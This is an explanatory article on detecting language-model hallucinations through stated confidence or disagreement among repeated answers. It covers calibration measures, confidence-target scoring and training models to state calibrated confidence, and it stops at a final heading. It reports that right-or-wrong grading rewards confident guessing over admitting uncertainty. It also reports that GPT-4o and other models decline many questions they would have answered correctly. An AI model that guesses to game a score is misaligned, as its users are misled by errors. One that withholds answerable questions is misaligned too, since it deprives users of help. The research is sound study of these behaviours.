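# Flagging Hallucinations by a Language Model's Stated Confidence or by Disagreement Among Its Answers

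## What are the two ways of flagging a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The text sometimes contains a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement that usually sounds as confident as the true ones around it. Researchers have tried two ways of flagging hallucinations. One is to get the model to express its confidence by asserting, hedging or declining to answer according to how likely it is to be right. The other is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

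In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A reader who saw only one of those dates had no sign that it might be wrong. If the model had answered "Probably 3 July, but I am not sure," the warning would have been in the answer itself. If the model never hedges, the reader could instead ask five times and get 3 July, 15 June, 3 July, 1 January and 3 July. None of these answers contains a warning, which appears only when the reader compares them and finds three different dates. This comparison takes five runs, meaning five complete generations of an answer, while reading a hedge takes one. Training a model to hedge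 well, and checking whether it does, usually take many.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes only some hallucinations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. The paper distinguishes confabulations from cases where a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

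An error that repeats in this way is a consistent error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by comparing the answer a model gives with all randomness switched off to fifteen more answers drawn with some randomness switched on. A wrong answer counts as consistent only if all fifteen mean the same thing as the first. This cutoff is a convention. An error that recurs in fourteen of the fifteen answers doesn't count as consistent, but it will often look consistent to someone who draws only five.

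Models tend to confabulate when asked about facts that appeared too rarely in their training data to be learned. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for a simplified version of this. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often in training text.

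### Sampling and temperature

Repeated answers can differ because a language model does not hold one stored answer to each question. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over texts. It works in tokens, pieces of words that are often three or four characters long, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

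p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The program writes an answer by sampling, which means that it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and draws the next. A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The program raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the next token in an answer is a month, with probabilities of 0.5 for July, 0.3 for June and 0.2 for January. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5 July rises to about 0.66 and January falls to about 0.11. As the temperature approaches 0, July's probability approaches 1.

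So five identical answers at temperature 0 are uninformative, because they would be identical whether July had a probability of 0.99 or 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues therefore drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. They drew one more at temperature 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, which they marked right or wrong.

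The reader sees only one sampled answer, and the finished sentence may not show any of this spread. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, and models learn them almost without error, but a stranger's date of birth follows no pattern (Kalai and colleagues draw this contrast in their 2026 paper). The words around the date are therefore well formed whether the date itself has strong support or is nearly random.

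Some models let users see the probabilities behind their answers, and these are informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probability the model put on an option matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* that many commercial services return only text. Users of those services can judge an answer only by what the model writes and how much its answers vary.

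### Three outputs that go by the name of confidence

Papers use "confidence" for several different things a model can write, and results about one do not necessarily hold for the others.

One way is to have the model state its confidence as a number, such as "80%", either with its answer or in reply to a separate request. Papers call this verbalized confidence, though "stated confidence" is a plainer name. The numbers are easy to check against the facts, given enough answers, but they can read oddly. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint, using the example of a program that reports being 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday, which few people want to hear.

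A model can also state its confidence with a hedge, such as "probably" or "I would guess". A hedge reads naturally, but the reader has to turn it into a degree of belief, and two readers may well do so differently. Before anyone can grade hedges, someone has to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

A model's decision whether to answer also indicates its confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. However, this decision gives much less information than a numerical confidence. "I don't know" shows at most that the model's chance of being right fell below some threshold, and it doesn't show what the threshold was unless the instructions set one (a confidence target). Two models that are equally likely to be right on each question can decline at very different rates if one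 has a higher threshold.

These outputs also interfere with one another. Valentin and colleagues prompted models for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and they note that some commercial models may decline to answer where one would expect a low number. A researcher who collects only the numbers would then miss some of the cases that low numbers should flag.

Disagreement among samples can also be expressed as a number. In the invented birthday example, three of the five answers were 3 July, so the share of answers that match the most common one, known as self-consistency, is 60%. Both methods therefore produce a score from 0 to 1, but only measurement can show whether 60% agreement corresponds to a 60% chance of being right.

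### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The usual example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

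Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties, and a model can easily have only one of them. A model that reports 60% on every question and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence flags no errors because right and wrong answers get the same number. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after a model reasons, gives this as a reason not to report calibration alone. A second model, also right 60% of the time, might report 95% on each right answer and 85% on each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, but someone who knew to distrust answers below 90% would catch every error.

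Three measures turn up in nearly all of the research. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

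Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect AUROC is 1. The curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other.

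For the two invented models the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | 60% on every answer | 95% if right, 85% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

The model that flags nothing gets the better Brier score. This isn't exactly a defect, because the score measures calibration and discrimination together, and here the second model's miscalibration outweighs its perfect ranking. Reading the second model's 95% as "right" and its 85% as "wrong" would repair it, but no relabelling can help a model that gives the same number every time. The Brier score does have an advantage over calibration error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model can push its calibration error towards zero just by reporting its overall accuracy on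 every question, while the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether this is a virtue. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* regards it as a weakness, since a user who sees "85%" wants the figure to mean something, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that it does. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC for this same property, arguing that stated confidence is often off-scale and that agreement among a few samples is coarse (five answers can agree only at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). AUROC seems the right choice for comparing the two methods, because neither score is a trustworthy probability to begin with.

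### Base rates and thresholds

An answer is either flagged or not, so someone has to choose the score below which answers are flagged. How useful the flags are then depends on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with, which no property of the score determines.

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then flags 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. A reader who checks every flagged answer will usually find nothing wrong, and may soon stop checking. But only 30 of the 750 unflagged answers are wrong, an error rate of 4%, compared with 10% for all the answers. Whether the detector is good enough therefore depends on whether its user needs most flags to be correct or needs fewer errors among the unflagged answers.

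The share of a detector's flags that are real errors depends on how often the model is wrong. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models' scores with and without a penalty for errors imply that they got between about 28% and 47% of the questions wrong. At 28%, the imaginary detector would catch 196 of 280 errors in 1,000 answers and wrongly flag 144 of the 720 right ones, so 58% of its flags would be real. Its AUROC could be the same as before, because AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer and ignores how many there are of each. For this reason *ChainUQ* (2026), among others, also reports a measure based on precision (the share of selected items that are what one was looking for), which it describes as particularly informative when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very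 unequal.

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let M be the harm from a missed error and F the harm from a false alarm. Flagging an answer with probability p of being right is worthwhile when (1 − p) × M exceeds p × F, that is, when p is below M ÷ (M + F). If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, one should flag every answer below 90%. But this rule needs p to be a real probability. If a score merely ranks answers well, its 90% mark might correspond to almost any error rate, and the only way to find out is to check. Valentin and colleagues therefore calibrate the raw score on answers already labeled right or wrong before applying a threshold.

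Even a method that computes its score without labels therefore needs labelled questions to set its threshold, and these have to resemble the questions the system will be asked. A model may be overconfident about medicine but not about geography, and a threshold that suits one subject will work poorly for the other. Farquhar and colleagues saw a related failure in a detector they trained on a model's internal activity, which performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

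A threshold can also miss its target error rate when the questions used to set it closely match the new ones. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used held-out labelled questions to find the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate among accepted answers within a fixed target, then applied it to new questions from the same benchmark. For one model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions, thresholds on entropy-based scores let through considerably more errors than the strict targets allowed. Too many wrong answers had some of the lowest entropy scores, so a stricter threshold could remove them only by rejecting nearly everything else.

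## What is behavioural calibration, and can a model be trained to have it?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating a confidence threshold in the question, so that the model itself decides whether to answer or decline, instead of having a person apply a threshold to its confidence score afterwards to decide what to flag. A model has behavioural calibration, in their strict sense, if at every threshold it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines when it is below. The idea came from their criticism of how researchers grade language models.

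### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore earns no more than an error, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose two models have learned the same facts and have low confidence in their answers to the same 300 of 1,000 questions. If one declines all 300 and the other guesses and gets 30 right, the second model scores 30 points higher but also gives 270 more wrong answers.

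Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that special tests for hallucination won't achieve much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Their argument about incentives is hard to dispute, but finding out how much of a given model's hallucination the incentive explains takes experiments that change the reward.

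### Scoring with a confidence target

The proposed remedy resembles the negative marking in some school exams. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, where t is a confidence target such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

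p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better than declining exactly when p is above t.

A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer at a target of 0.5, where an error loses 1 point and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. It should decline at a target of 0.75, where an error loses 3 points and the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. At 0.9, an error loses 9 points and the average falls to −3. At a target of 0, errors carry no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

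(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay at any confidence above two thirds. The same version also has a sentence that makes it optimal to decline when the chance of being right is greater than the target, where it must mean smaller.)

The American SAT used negative marking for years. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the target, and that established benchmarks should adopt this kind of scoring. When a test hides its penalty, a model that answers readily wins if the penalty is small and one that often abstains wins if it is large, so the ranking depends on the penalty the designer happened to pick. When the test states the target, a single model can be the best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. Arbitrary or even random targets would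 work for grading, so they don't have to match the harm an error would do in real use, which varies from one user to the next.

### Auditing a model across targets

Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing a model for behavioural calibration by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets. An auditor might put the same questions to the model at ten targets from 0 to 0.9 and count the right answers, errors and refusals at each. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into two conditions in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. At target t, more than a share t of the model's answers should be right, and less than a share t of the questions it declines should be ones it would have got right. The auditor can check the declined questions against the model's answers at target 0.

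Suppose a model with a target of 0.75 answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right. That is 80%, which meets the target. But if it would also have got 340 of the 400 questions it declined right, it is too cautious, because it is withholding answers that have an 85% chance of being right.

Averages like these can hide bad decisions. The 480 right answers could come from 400 questions that the model had a 95% chance of answering correctly and 200 that it had a 50% chance of answering correctly and should have declined. Comparing neighbouring targets helps to catch this. If the model drops those 200 questions when the target rises from 0.75 to 0.8, the auditor can see that it got only half of them right, when it should have got between 75% and 80%.

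The audit uses only whether each answer was right, wrong or withheld, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. Those are hard to interpret because a right answer may have exponentially many phrasings. The model's probability for a single date is split among "3 July", "July 3rd", "He was born on the third of July" and so on, so the probability of any one phrasing is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the date. The audit does require questions with known answers and many runs, since testing ten targets takes ten runs per question.

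### From a target in the prompt to a number in the answer

The obvious way to train a model is to use the scoring rule's points as the reward in reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, tried this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. For each mathematical question in training, they drew a random target between 0 and 1, wrote it into the prompt using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and rewarded the model by the formula above.

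The attempt failed because the trained model declined about as often whatever the target was. It declined too often at a target of 0, where it should always answer, and still gave wrong answers at a target of 1, where it should answer only if certain. Its error rate fell during training, but only because it declined more often at every target.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a noisy training signal. The penalty may also have contributed, because it grows without limit as the target approaches 1 (at 0.99, an error loses 99 points). Their later, successful method used a bounded version of the score and, for most variants, a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that the target in the prompt caused the failure.

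In the method that worked, the model always answers and states a confidence p between 0 and 1. A rule outside the model then withholds the answer if p is below t. Under the strict definition, the model itself must decline, but here the model and the rule do it together. The practical advantage is that one run works for every target, because changing the target changes only the rule's cutoff.

The reward comes from averaging the score over all targets. For this the score has to stay bounded. At any fixed t, multiplying every score by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1 leaves the better choice unchanged. After this adjustment a right answer earns 1, declining earns 2t − 1, and an error earns −1. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For every target below p the answer stands and earns 2v − 1, and for every target above p the rule declines and earns 2t − 1. With all targets weighted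 equally, the average is

∫₀ᵖ (2v − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = p(2v − 1) + (p − p²) = 2pv − p²

Let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². For any q, this is highest when p equals q, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

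A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and weather forecasters have used such rules for decades. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already reached the same reward by subtracting the Brier penalty (p − v)² from the ordinary reward v. The two formulas agree, since both give 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

Under this reward, a model gains nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, even though that is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model earns q² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it fails for some other proper scoring rules. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer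 with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The guarantee holds only for rules whose penalty is bounded and not too large compared with the point for a right answer.

### What training on the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers depend on combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate model to predict when the model trained with the ordinary reward would be right, which requires running two large models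 instead of one.

| Model | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

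The right-or-wrong reward gave the same results as a model that was right 63% of the time and wrote "100%" after every answer. Its stated confidence would be off by 37 points on average, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The two rewards differ only in whether they penalise misplaced confidence, so the results support the complaint about grading, at least for a model of this size.

The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA. Writing "62%" after every answer would already have given a Brier score of 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the stated confidence to the right level, and less came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The average probability of the words in the answer, which needs no confidence training, ranked the answers slightly better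 (an AUROC of 0.72), but it was far higher than the share of answers that were right.

This form of HotpotQA also makes it unusually easy to learn when to express doubt, since a model can often detect that a paragraph is missing. The six other datasets, which include SimpleQA and school mathematics, are a harder test. On those, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 while the AUROC stayed at 0.68. The model's confidence therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on new kinds of question, but it matched the actual rate of right answers less closely.

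Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, and the calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10. They got the best calibration by first showing the model 500 worked examples in which a stronger model analysed the uncertainty of a solution. However, the model's accuracy on other subjects then dropped markedly, perhaps because the examples overwrote some of what it had learned.

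### A small model against frontier models

Wu and colleagues trained their smaller model with the same reward and compared it with some of the strongest models of 2025, which they simply asked to state their confidence. Their main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 mathematics problems at least as hard as the hardest in the American AIME competition. They also tested their model on SimpleQA, although they had trained it only on mathematics. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the usual calibration error.

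| Model | Right on BeyondAIME | AUROC | Calibration error | Right on SimpleQA | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, reward 2pv − p² | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.431 | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 |
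| Grok-4 | – | – | – | 49.2% | 0.664 | 0.307 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

On the mathematics problems, the small model's AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.902, compared with 0.706 for GPT-5. Training with the right-or-wrong reward alone raised it to 0.786, so part of the rise did not depend on the new reward, but the remaining gain is still large. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, AUROC also rose, from about 0.88 with the right-or-wrong reward to about 0.95 with the new one, and accuracy did not fall.

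The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small model was trained to state its confidence on competition mathematics, while GPT-5 was only instructed to do so. AUROC also depends on how easy the wrong answers are to spot, and a weak model's failures on very hard problems may be easier to spot than a strong model's. GPT-5's calibration error was also slightly lower. With only 100 problems, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in this table mean little.

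Wu and colleagues' main measure is a different one, the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the same ratio when the model never declines. The model keeps an answer with stated confidence p at a fraction p of the thresholds, so the measure equals the logarithm of the ratio of mean confidence on right answers to mean confidence on wrong ones. The small model scored 0.802 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, the small model was about 2.2 times as confident when right as when wrong, and GPT-5 about 1.2 times. Stating more extreme confidences can raise this measure without ranking answers any better. A variant that Wu and colleagues trained with the most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 scored 1.097, although its AUROC was lower (0.854).

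They also claim that the training taught a transferable skill, with a calibration error on SimpleQA "on par with" Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The small model's error of 0.459 is close to Gemini's 0.451, but much higher than Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. Matching Gemini is also not much of an achievement here, because the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its calibration error implies that it stated a confidence of around 50% on average.

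Wu and colleagues count how often each model either answers correctly or withholds an error with a 50% confidence cutoff. The small model scored 54%, while a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored 94%. Some ability to rank answers did transfer, since the AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704 on a subject that the training never covered. This matches the pattern in the MIT experiment, and the confidence numbers would again need recalibrating for the new subject.

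### Confidence in each step of an answer

A single confidence score is of limited use for a long answer, which can be right in most places and wrong in one. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to split its final solution into steps and give a confidence and a short explanation for each. The aim is to highlight doubtful steps on the screen, since replacing them with "I don't know" would make the solution incoherent, because later steps build on earlier ones.

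The training data only record whether the final answer was right, not whether each step was, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number that can be scored with the reward 2pv − p². One way is to multiply them, which would be correct if the steps failed independently and the answer were right only when every step was. But in practice errors are not independent, and a wrong solution often contains several. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 80%. That is too high for the individual steps, but the product is about 11%, which is a sensible confidence for the whole solution, so the reward barely corrects the step confidences.

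The other rule takes the lowest of the step confidences. To reach 11% for the whole, the model must give 11% to one step, and it does best by choosing the step most likely to be wrong.

To test this, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the final answer and had it mark each step as right or wrong. On BeyondAIME, the minimum rule gave an AUROC of 0.788 for steps and the product rule 0.741, compared with 0.617 before training and 0.719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For whole answers, the product rule did better, at 0.883 compared with 0.863 for the minimum. The step scores depend on how accurately GPT-5 marked the steps. The model can also divide a solution into steps oddly. In one sample from the paper, it splits a solution into three "claims", one of which only states, with 100% confidence, that the preceding derivation is correct.

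PPO, the training algorithm they used for most variants, already includes a second network called the critic, which learns to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. Read at the end of an answer, the critic was the best calibrated of all their measures on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.061. But it was misleading as a source of step-by-step confidence, because its prediction fell where the model flagged a contradiction, often well after the step that had caused it. On SimpleQA its calibration error was 0.665.

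### Do models already decline according to their confidence?

Ordinary chat models sometimes decline to answer without any of this training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied what these refusals depend on. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model first had to choose one of the four options, and they recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. Later they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

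When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of questions right. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. When confidence rose by ten points, the chance of declining fell by about twelve points. The model declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

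So the refusals do follow confidence, but they didn't make the answers much more accurate. GPT-4o got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, only about five points more than when it had to answer everything. Assuming its answers would have stayed the same, it would have been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined. The prompt also encouraged it to decline, with a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it is better to be safe than sorry. With the same prompt, the four models in the main analysis declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which declined only 4%.

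To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged this activity separately over 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls its refusals. It is less certain that this is confidence in the answer, because they chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The difference in activity may therefore partly encode a readiness to decline.

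Their last experiment comes closest to the audit that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They instructed the model to decline if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, as it should, but it also declined at thresholds far below its confidence. With a confidence of 80%, it should answer at any threshold below 80%, but it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. By the same fitted rule, with a confidence of 60%, it would decline half the time at a threshold of about 10%.

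With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of the questions at every target below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made the model decline everything at a target of 100%. These models therefore have part of what behavioural calibration requires, because their refusals follow an internal estimate of confidence and become more frequent as the target rises. But the target in the instructions doesn't set the actual cutoff, and rewording the instructions can shift that cutoff a long way.

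### How far prompts alone can go

Most people who use commercial models can't train them, so it matters how much instructions alone can achieve. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined three kinds of instruction in one prompt. They asked for a confidence with the answer, stated the payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above 70%.

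They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. Whenever a model declined to answer, they asked again and made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld an error or a right answer. A lower error rate alone cannot show this, because a model can achieve one by declining at random and happening to answer only a few questions it gets right. Their score is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. A score of 1 means the model withheld every error and no right answers, and 0 means its refusals were unrelated to error.

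By default, the models almost never declined to answer. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and was wrong on 53.3% of those. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from March 2026, answered 99.9% and was wrong on 44.4%. Telling a model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain doesn't specify how uncertain it must be, and the effects were unpredictable. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 70%, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

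Zong and colleagues then compared their full prompt with a simple alternative that collects a stated confidence for every question and shows only the most confident answers. They set the alternative to show as many answers as the full prompt did.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong among these: sorting by stated confidence | Wrong among these: full prompt | Aim of refusals: sorting | Aim of refusals: full prompt |
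|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.275 | 0.490 |

They report that the full prompt improved the aim of refusals by 28.7% on average, but the results varied widely: a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a gain of 78% for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, sorting by stated confidence worked better. Either way, the improvement over an ordinary prompt is real, but a prompt adds nothing to what a model knows, and about a third of the answers that GPT-5 mini and Gemini still gave were wrong, as were about half of Llama's.

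Removing parts of the prompt showed that each one helped GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions and the aim of its refusals fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Without the request for a confidence, it answered only 25%, and the aim fell to 0.30 because it also withheld many right answers. Leaving out the principles had a smaller effect.

The most awkward finding for confidence targets is that GPT-5 mini responded too little to the size of the payoffs. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. A model that worked out its expected score would then answer only if it was more than 99% sure, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the payoff for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. The model should then have declined every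 question, since no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers that it would have got right.

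## Can the wording of an answer carry calibrated confidence?

Most chatbot answers are prose with neither a percentage nor a refusal, so any doubt has to come through phrases such as "probably", "I believe" or "it is unclear whether". Training a model to choose these phrases well is harder than training it to state a number, because readers differ over what probability a word like "likely" stands for. If a model uses "likely" for answers that are right 75% of the time, it seems underconfident to a reader who takes the word to mean 65% and overconfident to one who takes it to mean 85%.

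A paragraph also contains many claims. A short biography might give a birthplace, a profession, four employers and a prize, and get about half of them wrong, so the paragraph can't be marked simply right or wrong. It can also be unclear whether a hedge in the first sentence, such as "I believe", applies to the last one.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that words can convey where the uncertainty comes from. "It depends which John Smith you mean" and "I don't recall the year" might both go with a confidence of 50%, but the reader would need to clarify the question in the first case and check a reference book in the second.

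### Measuring calibration in the reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, got round the lack of a fixed scale by measuring calibration in the reader instead of the text. Somebody reads a passage and later meets a question that it bears on. The reader then spreads probability over the possible answers, for instance 80% on one diagnosis and 20% on another after reading a clinical note. The passage itself needs no confidence score. A model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its texts are calibrated:

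Pr(the reader's top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β

This is ordinary calibration, applied to the answer the reader considers most likely. A stricter version applies to all the probabilities the reader assigns. Across the cases where the reader gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, those answers should be right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

The definition also works for paragraphs that make many claims, since only the claims relevant to each question matter. Under the strict version, a doctor whose forecasts are calibrated can work out the expected harm of each treatment as if the true frequencies were known. Weaker versions give weaker guarantees. But the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another, so anyone who trains a model this way has to choose a reader to train it for.

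### Training on a simulated reader's forecasts

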